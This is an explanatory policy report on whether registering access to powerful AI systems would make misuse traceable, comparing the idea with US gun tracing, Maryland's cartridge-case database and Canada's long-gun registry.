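# Registering access to powerful AI systems: would it make misuse traceable, and at what cost?

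## What would a register of AI access record, and how would a trace work?

Access registration is a proposed policy under which a company or public office would record who may use a powerful AI system, or who has received a copy of it. If someone then used the system to commit fraud or design a poison, investigators could use the record to trace the harm back to a person. Similar records already exist for gun buyers, bank customers, phone users and website owners. Most evidence on how well registration works comes from those fields, because few people have yet tried it on AI.

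*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) suggested an early version of this idea for AI. A provider could try to make its system's text traceable to its source whenever police present a warrant, which the paper expected would discourage further misuse. Some companies have since introduced identity checks without such a law. Anthropic began asking some users of its chatbot Claude for a government ID and a live selfie when their activity looked fraudulent or abusive, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2023) proposed a register of models, rather than users, so that governments could learn who is training the most sophisticated systems. That register would not identify people who use a chatbot to commit crimes.

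### Following a fraud back to a person

Suppose a fraudster poses online as an invented woman, writes her messages with an AI chatbot, and persuades a widower in Leeds to send her £30,000. Scams of this type are common enough. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to target young men in Indonesia, using both manually typed ChatGPT prompts and an automated chatbot.

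The fraudster in the Leeds case used a hosted model, one that stays on its owner's computers. Tech Policy Press explains that everyday users reach such a model through a web page, while businesses build it into their own software through an application programming interface (API). An API lets one program send requests to another. Both kinds of user normally open an account. To show that it is allowed to use the API, a program sends an API key, a long secret string that belongs to the account. Anyone who obtains the key can use it. Accounts and keys are both access credentials. The provider can also keep a usage log, a record of each account's requests and the model's answers.

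A White House executive order from January 2021 shows what a register could record about the person behind an account. The order called for rules requiring American cloud companies to record details about each foreign customer who rents computing power. These were the customer's name, national identification number and address, the means and source of payment, an email address and telephone number, and the internet address, date and time of each access. The list doesn't include what customers do with the machines. A register of AI access that included usage logs would go further, because the logs contain the customers' conversations with the AI.

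For the police to get from the widower's phone to the fraudster, five things have to go right.

For a trace to begin, somebody has to notice the harm and report it. A man who has lost £30,000 will notice sooner or later, though he may be too embarrassed to tell anyone. Other harms are harder to notice. *Untangling attribution* (Clark and Landau, 2010), a paper on tracing internet attacks, contrasts attacks that flood a website with traffic, which are obvious, with the theft of files, which is usually stealthy and small in scale.

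The police then have to match the messages to a provider and an account. The text of a love letter doesn't show which company's model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all. Anderljung and Hazell describe one remedy, in which the provider keeps a database of everything its model has written and searches it for the suspect text. They concede that this raises privacy concerns, takes a lot of computing and sometimes produces false matches. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reproduces six posts from six accounts on X whose text OpenAI had matched to comments from a single ChatGPT account. But comparing posts with one suspect account is far easier than starting from a message and searching the records of every provider that might have produced it. Sometimes an email address is enough to make the link. In a case that OpenAI's *Cyber Operation*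 (2025) describes, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an address that, according to other reports, also sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords.

A trace can also start with the provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers eight months in which the company's staff found operations that were misusing Claude, shut them down and, where they thought it appropriate, passed intelligence to the authorities. In such cases, the account is known from the start, and the difficulty is finding the victims.

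Even if the police find the right account, its log must still exist when they ask for it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while people are using them, reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. A romance scam can last for months before the victim suspects anything. Legal process is also slow. The White House complained in 2021 that foreign attackers moved to new infrastructure and destroyed the evidence before American officials could obtain it. The Leeds fraudster cannot easily destroy a log on the provider's computers, but the provider may delete it on schedule before the police ask for it.

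The account must also be in a real person's name. If the provider asked only for an email address, the fraudster may have entered any name. If he bought access from a reseller, a business that passes on another company's model, the AI company's records show the reseller, not him. Clark and Landau describe the same gap in ordinary internet services: when A asks B for something and B calls on C to supply it, C does not learn who A is. The White House order lists foreign resellers among the ways attackers escape notice.

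Finally, a trace leads to the culprit only if the registered person committed the misuse. He may have shared the account with family or colleagues. A thief may have copied his API key or opened the account with his stolen passport. Or he may have made a straw purchase, registering in his own name for someone who wished to stay off the record. A US appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, considered a similar problem in *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzalez* (2018). A film's copyright owner had sued the registered subscriber of an internet connection that somebody had used to share the film illegally. The court held that registration alone did not make it reasonable to infer that the subscriber was the culprit, since several people and devices can use one connection.

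Even a trace that correctly identifies who used an account may not reach the person who organised the misuse. In a report on scam accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia, OpenAI cautioned that the people who conduct such scams can themselves be victims of exploitation, so a trace might end at a captive in a scam compound.

### The arithmetic of a trace

The chance of a correct identification is the product of five probabilities:

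P(correct identification) = P(N) × P(M | N) × P(L | N, M) × P(R | N, M, L) × P(D | N, M, L, R)

Here N means that someone notices and reports the harm, M that investigators match it to the right provider and account, L that the log still exists, R that the account is in a real person's name, and D that this person did the act. The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability covers only cases in which all the earlier events happened. The formula does not require the five events to be independent.

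Nobody has measured these quantities for AI. The numbers in the table are invented, and serve only to show how the multiplication behaves.

| What has to go right | Illustrative chance | Cases left out of 1,000 | Cases left with stricter identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices and reports the harm | 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| Investigators match it to an account | 0.6 | 300 | 300 |
| The log still exists | 0.8 | 240 | 240 |
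| The account is in a real person's name | 0.7, or 0.95 with stricter checks | 168 | 228 |
| That person did the act | 0.8 | 134 | 182 |

So 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 comes to about 13%. If the provider starts to require passports and selfies, and the share of accounts in real names rises from 0.7 to 0.95, the result rises to about 18%. Even flawless identity checks would raise it only to 19%, because 760 of the 1,000 cases drop out before anyone looks up the name.

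In the same table, about 34 of the 168 real people on record under the looser checks did not do the act. Under the stricter checks, that number rises to about 46 because more traces end in a real name.

This also assumes that fraudsters would carry on as before, which they probably wouldn't. If stricter checks drove more of them to use stolen or borrowed identities, and the chance that the recorded person did the act fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the overall figure would drop back to just under 14%, erasing nearly all the gain. Fraudsters might also make themselves harder to match to any account. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, a sceptical essay from a libertarian think tank, points out that a user can easily spread a task across several accounts or providers.

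The formula, however, applies to a single harm, and fraudsters rarely stop at one. If a fraudster has twenty victims and each has an even chance of reporting him, independently of the rest, the chance that nobody does is about one in a million. That makes noticing almost certain and doubles the illustrative total to about 27%. Registration therefore looks better suited to mass fraud than to a single inconspicuous act.

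### When a name is only a lead

A trace may be useful even if it produces only a lead, which is a recorded name that helps an investigation without showing that this person committed the act. An identification requires evidence that the person did it. Clark and Landau found that investigators make a similar distinction. They quote an FBI agent who would be content if a network address led him to a building, where he might then get a search warrant. But the aim, in the words they report, is still to find the person responsible: "you're not looking for a computer; you're looking for a person." They add that evidence from searches and from following the money may persuade a jury more than proof of somebody's identity online, however robust the technology behind it.

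In the Leeds case, the police could find leads even from an account in a false name. The log might hold conversations with other victims, and the account might carry a payment card or an internet address that turns up in another file. A straw purchaser presumably knows who asked him to open the account. On the illustrative figures, 240 cases in 1,000 lead to a surviving log and 134 end with the right person, so a register would supply more leads than identifications.

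The ruling in *Cobbler Nevada* concerned home internet connections, so it applies only partly to AI accounts. An account with a password is tied more closely to one person than a household's Wi-Fi is, but an API key shared by forty programmers is tied much less closely. In either case, the police would need evidence beyond the register before treating the account holder as the offender, and an innocent person may have to explain himself in the meantime.

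### Refusing, deterring and tracing

A government or company can use the same register to refuse people access, to deter them from misuse, or to trace them afterwards. The White House order cites all three aims. Each has different requirements, and evidence that a register achieves one is only weak evidence that it achieves the others.

Refusing an applicant requires something to check them against. Anderljung and Hazell mention lists of known scammers and potential terrorists, and the Entity List, on which the US government places foreign parties subject to trade restrictions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats vetting users as a way to prevent misuse, and models it on know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require banks to check who their customers are. These checks don't require a usage log, but they do nothing about a fraudster with a clean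 record. Even the Cato Institute, which opposes broad KYC duties for AI, accepts such checks when a company gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems.

Deterrence depends on tracing, or at least on people believing that tracing works. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* argues that if nobody can establish who is responsible for an attack, nobody can punish them, and future attacks become hard to deter. Supporters of registration sometimes overlook how much a trace requires. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which concerns the computing power needed to train large models, presents verified identities, declared purposes and auditable records as enough to make access traceable and so deter misuse. Verified identities improve one of the five probabilities, and good records improve another. Someone must still notice the harm, match it to an account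 and prove the act. Even then, a fraudster in a country that ignores foreign subpoenas may not be deterred.

Clark and Landau doubted that even near-perfect identification would deter attackers. They considered a proposal to attach a personal identifier, like a licence plate, to every packet, the small unit in which data crosses the internet. They objected that sophisticated attackers break into one person's computer and use it to attack another, so the identifier would belong to an earlier victim. A stolen API key would mislead a trace in much the same way.

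A large part of tracing's appeal is that the provider has to do less when someone signs up. Clark and Landau give the example of an emergency room, where it may be best to let any doctor open a patient's records immediately if the hospital identifies the doctor thoroughly and logs the request. Anderljung and Hazell argue similarly that an AI filter that blocks dangerous answers will also block some harmless ones, while a measure that only makes output traceable should barely affect ordinary use. The Cato Institute disagrees, arguing that researchers and journalists will stop asking certain questions once they know that someone is keeping the answers for possible government review.

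### Copies, credentials and guns

The Leeds fraudster might have avoided the provider by using an open-weight model. The developer of such a model lets anyone download its weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, note that people can then use and modify the model without the developer's oversight or control. They put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the fraudster would have lost little capability by switching.

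A register of access records who holds a credential for a hosted service. The provider handles every request, so it can log each one and cancel the credential if it sees abuse. A register of transfers records who received a copy of a model, and when. The recipient then runs the model on their own machine, where no provider keeps a log. If 400,000 people had downloaded the model behind the Leeds messages, a complete register of transfers would give the police 400,000 names, unless a hidden fingerprint in each copy narrowed the list.

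A service can also combine the two arrangements. Ansari distinguishes the developer who trains a model from the deployer who runs it for others and the user who sends it questions. When a deployer offers a downloaded model as a paid service, somebody can register access again, but the deployer holds the record of users, and the developer may never see it.

Some dangerous tools would not appear in either kind of register. Anderljung and Hazell describe how, in 2021, two researchers took a drug-discovery program that normally penalised toxic molecules and changed it to search for them. They ran it for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook and got a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some of which the program predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built the program from public data and software, so there was no credential to issue and no transfer to record. Anderljung and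 Hazell still favour offering such programs only as hosted services, with a log of what each user produces, because this would at least reduce the number of people able to do harm.

Gun registration is the obvious comparison. A gun is a single object with a serial number, and police who recover one can ask who bought it, though the buyer may not be the person who fired it. After an AI-written fraud, police recover the message, which is more like the bullet than the gun. Thousands of people anywhere in the world may be using the same hosted model at once. Someone who passes on a downloaded model also still has it afterwards, unlike someone who sells a gun.

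A register of access to hosted AI could hold far more information about use than any gun register, because an AI provider can record the time and text of every use, while a gun dealer records only the sale. However, both kinds of record identify only the person who acquired the gun or opened the account, and the police still have to show who used it.

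## How often does tracing a gun lead to the person who used it?

When American police trace a gun, they usually learn who bought it from a shop. But only about 10% of traces in 2022 and 2023 showed that the buyer had the gun when police recovered it, and even then the buyer may not have fired it. The federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) carries out the traces and receives more than 600,000 requests a year.

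### From serial number to buyer

Suppose police in Chicago find a pistol under a parked car. They can use its serial number and business records to trace it, as ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment* (2023) describes. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires manufacturers and importers to mark every gun with a serial number. It also requires each licensed business that handles the gun to record where it came from and where it went.

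The Chicago police send a description of the pistol, including its serial number, to ATF's National Tracing Center. The centre first searches the records it already holds, according to Cook and Braga's *Comprehensive Firearms Tracing*, a 2001 analysis of ATF's data. These records come from dealers who have closed and from reports of customers who bought several handguns at once. If the pistol isn't there, ATF asks the manufacturer which wholesaler received it, asks the wholesaler which dealer received it, and then asks the dealer for the buyer's name. Each business must answer within 24 hours. The dealer finds the name on the form the customer filled in when buying the pistol, and ATF passes the name to the Chicago police.

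The trace normally ends with this first retail buyer. If a dealer later took the pistol back and resold it, ATF can sometimes find that sale and name the last known retail buyer instead. It has no routine way to follow a sale between private individuals.

ATF has to contact one business after another because Congress banned a central register in 1986. The law, published in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), bars new regulations that would move dealers' records to a government facility or set up "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions or dispositions".

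Congress designed the system to leave records with dealers, but the 1968 Act requires dealers that close to send theirs to ATF. ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026) puts this archive at about 1.3 billion images, which staff cannot search by a person's name. According to ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*, ATF used these records to complete 46% of the 1,276,796 traces that police requested in 2022 and 2023. In 1999, the figure was 8.5%.

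ATF may soon shrink that archive. Dealers must keep their sales records until they close, and ATF then keeps them indefinitely. In May 2026, the agency proposed limiting retention to either 20 or 30 years. ATF argues that old records cost dealers money and become less useful as guns change hands privately, and that 89% of successful traces in the 2024 fiscal year used records less than 20 years old. The remaining 11% came to 49,920 traces, of which 29,377 relied on records more than 30 years old. Parsons (2026), writing for the campaign group Everytown, objects in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* that the rule could hinder roughly 50,000 traces a year. That is close to ATF's count for a 20-year limit, so the dispute is mostly about whether those traces justify the expense of keeping the records.

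### Who had the gun?

ATF identified a purchaser for 411,207 (79.8%) of the 515,121 guns that police recovered in the United States in 2023 and submitted for tracing, up from about 54% in 1999. Many traces fail for clerical reasons. According to ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024), which covers 2017 to 2021, the most common reason was that police sent incomplete or invalid details, which happened in 7.2% of all traces. Dealers lacked the necessary record in another 5.0%. The gun was too old to trace in 3.4%, and part or all of its serial number was missing in 2.5%.

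A successful trace gives ATF the name of a buyer. ATF can then compare it with the name of the possessor, the person police connected with the gun when they recovered it. The table shows the results for guns recovered in 2022 and 2023.

| Result of the trace | Guns | Share of guns traced to a buyer | Share of all traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer and possessor were the same | 105,956 | 12.8% | 10.2% |
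| Buyer and possessor were different | 460,173 | 55.8% | 44.4% |
| Buyer known, possessor unknown | 258,694 | 31.4% | 25.0% |
| No buyer identified | 211,857 | – | 20.4% |
| Total | 1,036,680 | | 100% |

The 105,956 matches are about 10% of the 1,036,680 traces and about 19% of the 566,129 guns for which both people are known.

That 19% is the nearest real counterpart to the last probability in the trace formula for AI, the chance that the recorded person did the act. The invented example used 80%. AI accounts can change hands too, but their records may well identify the right person more often than gun records do, because a provider can ask an account's holder to prove their identity again, while a gun can pass from owner to owner for decades.

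A match between buyer and possessor doesn't mean the trace solved a crime, since ATF can compare the two only if police already have the possessor's name, often because they caught someone with the gun. A trace is more likely to give police a new suspect when they find a gun and don't know who had it, as with the pistol under the car. The figures don't show how often the buyer of such a gun was the culprit. It may well be less than 19% of the time, because someone who bought a gun in his own name has a good reason not to leave it behind.

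A trace can still help when the buyer isn't the person who used the gun. The buyer may be able to say whom he sold it to, or when it disappeared from his house. In important cases, ATF sometimes interviews each successive owner to reconstruct the gun's full history, but Cook and Braga describe this as expensive and far from routine.

The figures also don't describe crime guns in general. ATF warns that traced guns are not a random sample and that some were never used in a crime. *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story* (Asher, 2026) found that nearly 10% of traced guns came from violent crimes, while many came from weapons offences or were simply found. Most guns used in violence never reach the tracing centre. Cook and Braga estimated that police recovered perhaps a tenth of the murder weapons used in 1999.

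Cook and Braga's data on cities in a federal tracing programme show how few murder investigations could end with a trace that named the gun's possessor. In 1999, those cities submitted 1,427 handguns connected with homicides. ATF traced 818 of them, and 265 of those were no more than three years old. Police had a possessor's name for 149 of these newer guns, and in about 18 of those cases (12%) the possessor was the original buyer. They didn't report matches for older guns, which had had more time to change hands.

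### How guns leave the record

ATF's "time-to-crime" is the period between a gun's last known sale by a dealer and its recovery by police. The median was 2.9 years in 2023, up from 2.1 years in 2021 but down from 4.2 in 2017. An AI provider that deleted its logs after 30 days could not help with a case that surfaced years later, though many AI frauds probably surface sooner.

During those years, an owner may sell the gun privately. Federal law doesn't require private sellers to record the sale or check the buyer's background. About 85% of the crime guns police recover have gone through at least one private sale, according to an estimate cited in *New Approaches to Understanding and Regulating Primary and Secondary Illegal Firearms* (Pierce, Braga and colleagues, 2013). For most of these guns, the federal trace ends with somebody who gave up the gun before the crime.

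A thief may also take the gun. ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* counts more than a million guns that owners and businesses reported stolen between 2017 and 2021, over 95% of them from private citizens. If the owner reported the theft, the police know to look for someone else. If he didn't, he may have to persuade them that he no longer had the gun.

In a straw purchase, someone buys a gun for another person, so the sale record names the buyer and not the intended recipient. The buyer can pass the background check and gives a real name, so stricter identity checks would not reveal the recipient. ATF's investigations of gun trafficking between 2017 and 2021 most often involved straw purchases and unlicensed dealing. In one survey that Cook and Braga cite, 32% of young inmates had asked somebody to buy them a gun from a shop. A straw buyer can be a valuable lead, but Pierce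 and colleagues note that straw buyers are difficult to prosecute.

Prisoners' accounts also suggest that few criminals appear in dealers' records. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* (Laqueur, McCort and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2016 national survey of prisoners who had a gun during their offence. Only 7% said they had bought it from a licensed dealer under their own name, while 43% said they got it on the illicit market, 25% from family or friends or as a gift, and 6% by stealing it.

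Some guns, known as "ghost guns", never enter the record because people assemble them at home from parts, without a serial number or a sale to a named buyer. Police submitted 1,629 suspected home-made guns for tracing in 2017 and 19,273 in 2021, although ATF attributes part of the rise to officers learning to recognise them. In California, such guns made up about 20% of recovered crime guns by 2021.

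Laqueur and colleagues note that home-made guns spread earlier and faster in places with stricter gun laws, such as California, probably because people who could not buy guns legally looked for another source. A register of AI accounts might likewise push some users towards open-weight models, and switching would probably be easier than building a pistol.

### Adding later sales to the record

California requires almost every gun transfer, including private sales, to go through a licensed dealer, who reports it to the state. With this fuller record, a trace can continue past the first buyer if people obey the law.

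Pierce and colleagues tested what these reports added to federal traces. Among guns that California police recovered between 2003 and 2006, they found 10,273 that appeared in both ATF's trace data and the state's sale records. For 1,978 of these (19.3%), the state had recorded a later transaction than ATF had found. When the researchers replaced the buyer ATF had identified with the latest one, the share of guns whose buyer was also the possessor rose from 23.8% to 31.3%, and the median time-to-crime fell from 4.33 years to 3.54.

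This added 765 matches. Cases with too little information to compare the two people fell by 524, and cases with two different people fell by 241. Much of the gain may therefore have come from more complete details about buyers, as well as from finding later owners. Even with the better records, nearly half of the guns had a possessor other than the last recorded buyer.

The study also left out every gun without a Californian sale record, so its results are more favourable than they would be for all crime guns. According to Laqueur and colleagues, the state had a record of at least one transaction for only 40% to 43% of the handguns police recovered each year between 2010 and 2019. By 2021, the figure had fallen to 28%, as home-made guns and guns from other states became more common.

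An AI provider could look for signs that an account had changed hands, such as a new payment card or a sudden move to another country, without waiting for anyone to report the transfer. But users can share an account without leaving obvious signs.

### Tracing the sellers

Even when individual traces fail to identify an offender, thousands of them together can show where criminals get their guns. If many guns from one shop turn up at crime scenes within months of being sold, investigators have a reason to inspect the shop. ATF treats a gap of under three years between a gun's first retail sale and its recovery by police as a possible sign of trafficking. Cook and Braga also found that guns sold several at a time moved into criminal use unusually quickly.

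They report that 1.2% of licensed dealers accounted for 57% of successful traces in 1998. A shop that sells more guns will usually have more of them traced, so this is weaker evidence of misconduct by a few dealers than it seems. Laqueur and colleagues found that 10% of Californian dealers had sold 95% of the crime guns linked to a dealer. After they adjusted for the number of guns each dealer sold, about 12.5% of dealers accounted for close to 25% of crime guns. Some dealers still sold a disproportionate share, but the imbalance was much smaller than in the raw figures. A shop in a violent neighbourhood may also have more guns traced to it without breaking any law.

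ATF has used traces to identify dealers linked to at least 25 crime guns in a year and sent them letters demanding more information. KIOS's *Gun control group sues ATF over records release* (2026) reports that the agency paused this programme in 2025. A firearms trade association had complained that the letters served to "name-and-shame" shops for crimes they had no part in. The gun control group Brady is suing to obtain the letters.

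The government also used data on dealers to justify tougher inspections. Salon's *How Trump reversed Biden’s crackdown on gun trafficking* (2026) describes a 2021 policy under which dealers who wilfully broke the law lost their licences. Revocations rose from fewer than 50 a year to 181 in 2023, before the Trump administration repealed the policy. Homicides fell over the same period, but criminologists pointed to several causes, including recovery from the pandemic, so we can't tell from the fall how much the policy achieved.

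AI companies could use their records in a similar way, for example to find a reseller whose customers keep committing fraud, even without knowing the customers' names. They would need to adjust for size, as Laqueur and colleagues did, or the largest resellers would always look the most suspicious.

### Does tracing solve more crimes?

No study appears to isolate the effect of tracing on the share of gun crimes that police solve. The nearest evidence comes from crime gun intelligence centres, where police combine traces with the National Integrated Ballistic Information Network (NIBIN), a federal database of images of cartridge cases from crime scenes and confiscated guns. The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers gun violence, cites an evaluation from Tulsa that found firearm-related arrests rose 150% after the city's centre entered more evidence into NIBIN. A rise in arrests does not necessarily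 mean that police solved more crimes, and The Trace cautions that it is hard to separate the effects of the centres from those of the tools they use.

*Evaluation of Phoenix Crime Gun Intelligence Center* (Katz, 2021) has the same difficulty. The centre served the whole city from the start, which ruled out a randomised trial, so the evaluation compared investigations and prosecutions before and after it opened in October 2017. The cases it examined were connected with NIBIN, and other changes in the city could also have affected them. The Joyce Foundation's *Optimizing Crime Gun Intelligence* credits tracing and NIBIN together with raising the share of gun crimes solved in cities such as Milwaukee, so the contribution of tracing alone is again unknown.

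*Can Homicide Detectives Improve Homicide Clearance Rates?* (Braga and Dusseault, 2018) used a stronger statistical design to study Boston, but it evaluated a broad reform of homicide investigations rather than tracing itself. Better evidence on tracing would be hard to collect, partly because Congress has restricted access to trace data since the early 2000s.

### Maryland's cartridge cases

Police can begin an ordinary trace only once they have the gun. Maryland tried to make tracing possible without it. A fired pistol leaves distinctive scratches on the cartridge case, the metal shell that held the bullet and powder. Under a law passed in 2000, manufacturers had to fire every new handgun before it went on sale in the state and supply the empty case. State police photographed the cases, hoping that a case from a crime scene would match an image and lead them to the gun's buyer.

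According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Public Safety* (2005), the police had by then collected about 35,000 cartridge cases. Investigators had requested a match 160 times and obtained four matches. The police laboratory found that results depended too much on how individual technicians took and compared the images. It also noted that the guns in the database were not generally the types found at crime scenes. The police defended the system in 2003, saying it needed time, but recommended suspending it a year later.

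Maryland stopped taking images of cartridge cases in 2007, but the law remained in force and the cases kept arriving. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Public Safety* (2015) reports 304,548 cartridge cases and 26 matches, a match rate of 0.0085%. The state's DNA database had a match rate of 1.8%.

*Md. ends gun ‘fingerprint’ database after 15 failed years*, a 2015 *Baltimore Sun* article by Cox, puts the total cost at about $5 million, or roughly $190,000 per match. In all 26 cases, the police already knew which gun they were looking for, so the collection never found a suspect, though it could strengthen the evidence against one. In a 2004 murder case, for example, detectives suspected that Robert Garner had used a pistol his girlfriend had bought a month earlier. They retrieved that pistol's cartridge case from the collection and matched it to the scene, but they had already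 charged Garner. NBC Washington reports that prosecutors presented the match at his trial and the victim's family thought it had persuaded the jury.

Maryland had little trouble collecting cartridge cases but struggled to match them, since the software sometimes returned hundreds of possible matches for one case. An AI provider could search its logs for a fraudulent message more easily if the message was unedited, because it can match the log word for word, whereas two cases from the same gun may look different in photographs. The provider would lose that advantage if the fraudster rewrote or translated the message.

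Maryland repealed the requirement in 2015. New York had already stopped funding a similar database in 2012, after it too had no success.

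## Do firearm registries help to solve or prevent crimes?

Firearm registries help police find out which guns a person owns and take them away if the person becomes dangerous. It is much less certain that registries reduce gun crime. Canada required owners to register ordinary rifles and shotguns until 2012, and researchers still disagree about whether this prevented any killings.

### Licensing owners and registering guns

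A gun licence permits a person to own guns. Officials may first check the applicant's criminal record or require a safety course. Registration links a particular gun to its owner, who must report any later sale. A country can have either without the other. Canada now requires a licence from every gun owner but registers only handguns and certain other weapons.

Suppose a licensed owner in Alberta buys six rifles and sells one to a man who has no licence. Police find the rifle after a robbery. Without a register, they may be able to trace it to the shop and then to the first owner, but he can say he sold it years ago to somebody who showed him a licence. With a register, he would have had to report that sale, so if the rifle is still in his name, he has to explain why he didn't.

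The Supreme Court of Canada relied on this connection when it upheld the country's gun law in 2000. It reasoned that without registration, nobody could make sure that the recipient of a gun had a licence. The *Canadian Firearms Program Evaluation* (2010) quotes this passage from the ruling. The evaluation is from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force, which has run the firearms programme since 2006.

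Governments often introduce licensing and registration together because the two support each other, which makes it hard for researchers to separate their effects. Canada's 1995 law, Bill C-68, required licences for all owners and registration for all guns, but it also lengthened sentences for some gun crimes and prohibited many small handguns. Australia's 1996 reforms similarly combined licensing and registration with a ban on many semi-automatic guns and a programme to buy them back.

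### A billion dollars

Canada had required owners to register handguns since 1934. Bill C-68 extended the requirement to long guns (rifles and shotguns), which make up most of the country's guns. Owners needed a licence by January 2001 and had to register every gun by January 2003. The government wanted the law to keep guns from people who shouldn't have them and to help police investigate gun crimes.

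The Department of Justice told Parliament in 1995 that Canada's firearms programme would cost 119 million Canadian dollars to set up and bring in $117 million in fees, for a net cost to taxpayers of $2 million. By 2002 the department had spent about $688 million and expected the total to pass $1 billion by 2005, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Department of Justice — Costs of Implementing the Canadian Firearms Program* (2002). The Office's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006) put the net cost up to March 2005 at $946 million. These sums include licensing, so the long-gun registry alone cost less.

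Part of the trouble was that about 90% of applications contained errors or omissions, when the department had expected mistakes in 20% of licence applications and 40% of registration applications. It had also expected processing a registration to cost $4.60, but later raised the figure to $16.28 for an owner's first gun. Five provinces declined to run the programme, so the federal government had to run it there.

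The department also built its computer system while the rules were still changing. By 1999, the department had ordered more than 1,000 changes to the design. Even a small change to a form could take months and cost millions. The system was meant to hold detailed descriptions of guns for criminal investigations, with far more detail than officials needed to issue licences and certificates.

To get more guns registered, the government then accepted incomplete descriptions. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada reported that the details of almost 142,000 registered guns were verified for the first time when the guns changed hands after October 2004. Officials had to correct the make of 12% and the serial number of 3%, and a wrong serial number could make a gun impossible to trace.

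The auditors did not examine whether the programme reduced crime. But they criticised the agency in charge for reporting how many licences and certificates it issued without showing how this reduced deaths or injuries.

Canada had already spent most of the billion dollars by 2009. The RCMP evaluation cites an estimate that ending long-gun registration would save between $1.2 million and $3.7 million in the first year, and at most about $4 million a year after that. Planned spending for the whole programme was $86.5 million in 2008–09. So although the billion-dollar cost was a strong argument against building such a registry, it gave little reason to close one that already existed.

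The Canadian government closed the registry anyway. Ministers called it costly and ineffective, and from 2006 they used repeated amnesties to protect owners of unregistered long guns from prosecution. In April 2012, Bill C-19 abolished the duty to register most long guns, though owners still needed a licence.

### What did police look up?

Supporters of the registry often pointed out how frequently police used it. The RCMP evaluation breaks down the average number of daily searches of the firearms database.

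| Search by | Daily searches, 2003 | Daily searches, 2009 | Share in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's name | 1,561 | 6,722 | 68.5% |
| Address | 27 | 2,606 | 26.6% |
| Gun's serial number | 128 | 271 | 2.8% |
| Other | 95 | 207 | 2.1% |
| Total | 1,811 | 9,806 | 100% |

Fewer than 3% of searches started with a serial number, as a trace normally does. That is still almost 99,000 searches a year, though the figures don't record how many were related to crimes. Most searches started with a name or an address. For example, an officer on the way to a violent argument might want to know whether there are guns in the house.

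Many of these searches were automatic. Several police forces, including Toronto's, had set up their computers to search the firearms database whenever an officer looked someone up in the main national police database. The totals therefore don't measure how often officers read the results or acted on them.

Gary Mauser, a criminologist who opposed the registry, argued before a parliamentary committee that people who quoted the totals were confusing the long-gun registry with the wider database (openparliament.ca, 2010). The RCMP's description of that database supports his argument. It held information on every licence holder as well as on registered guns, so an officer who searched for a name could have learned that someone had a gun licence even without the long-gun registry.

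Police officers disagreed about the registry's value. In one survey, 81% of officers trained to use the database said it had helped in major operations. Others told the RCMP's evaluators that they always assumed a gun was present, or that they didn't trust the records because so many guns were missing from them. Their caution makes sense, because an officer can't assume an address is safe just because the registry shows no guns there.

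The evaluation's accounts of particular cases are better evidence. In one case, a man had reportedly pointed a rifle at a co-worker and threatened to kill him. Police found nine long guns registered in his name, obtained a warrant and recovered all nine, including the rifle. Without the register, they might have recovered fewer. In Quebec, a family asked police to remove guns from the home of a suicidal relative. The officers knew from the register how many guns to collect, but they also found some that he had never registered.

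In both cases, the police already knew whose guns they wanted. The register helped them disarm that person, which may prevent a crime, but it didn't identify an unknown offender. The RCMP concluded that the programme was cost-effective, but it was evaluating its own programme and relied heavily on interviews.

### Did fewer people die?

Canada's homicide rate had been falling since the 1970s, so a further fall after 1995 would not by itself show that the new law worked. Researchers have therefore used interrupted time series analysis, estimating the trend before a law took effect and testing whether the rate departed from it afterwards.

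The master's paper *Effet de l'assouplissement du contrôle des armes à feu sur les homicides* (Viau-Deschênes, 2018) applied this method to Quebec, Ontario and Alberta between 1974 and 2016. Neither Bill C-68 nor the abolition of the registry had a detectable effect on homicides with long guns. Bill C-68 did affect homicides with handguns and prohibited weapons in Quebec, and for a while in Alberta, but not in Ontario. Canada already registered handguns, so long-gun registration is unlikely to explain this effect. The longer sentences or the ban on small handguns seem more plausible.

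The 2012 abolition is a weaker test than it looks, because the registry was already poorly enforced. Owners had lived with amnesties for six years, and many of the people the RCMP's evaluators interviewed thought they no longer had to register. Comparing the years before and after abolition therefore doesn't show what would have happened if Canada had abolished a registry that owners took seriously.

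*Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada* (Langmann, 2020) examined laws that took effect in 1991, 1994 and 2001, and found no overall benefit. Among men aged 45 to 59, gun suicides fell after the first two laws while suicides by hanging rose. But these laws introduced screening, training and licensing, so the study is only indirect evidence about registration. Global News describes Langmann as a vocal opponent of gun control. This is relevant because the results of such studies depend on the researcher's choices, though it doesn't make his calculations wrong.

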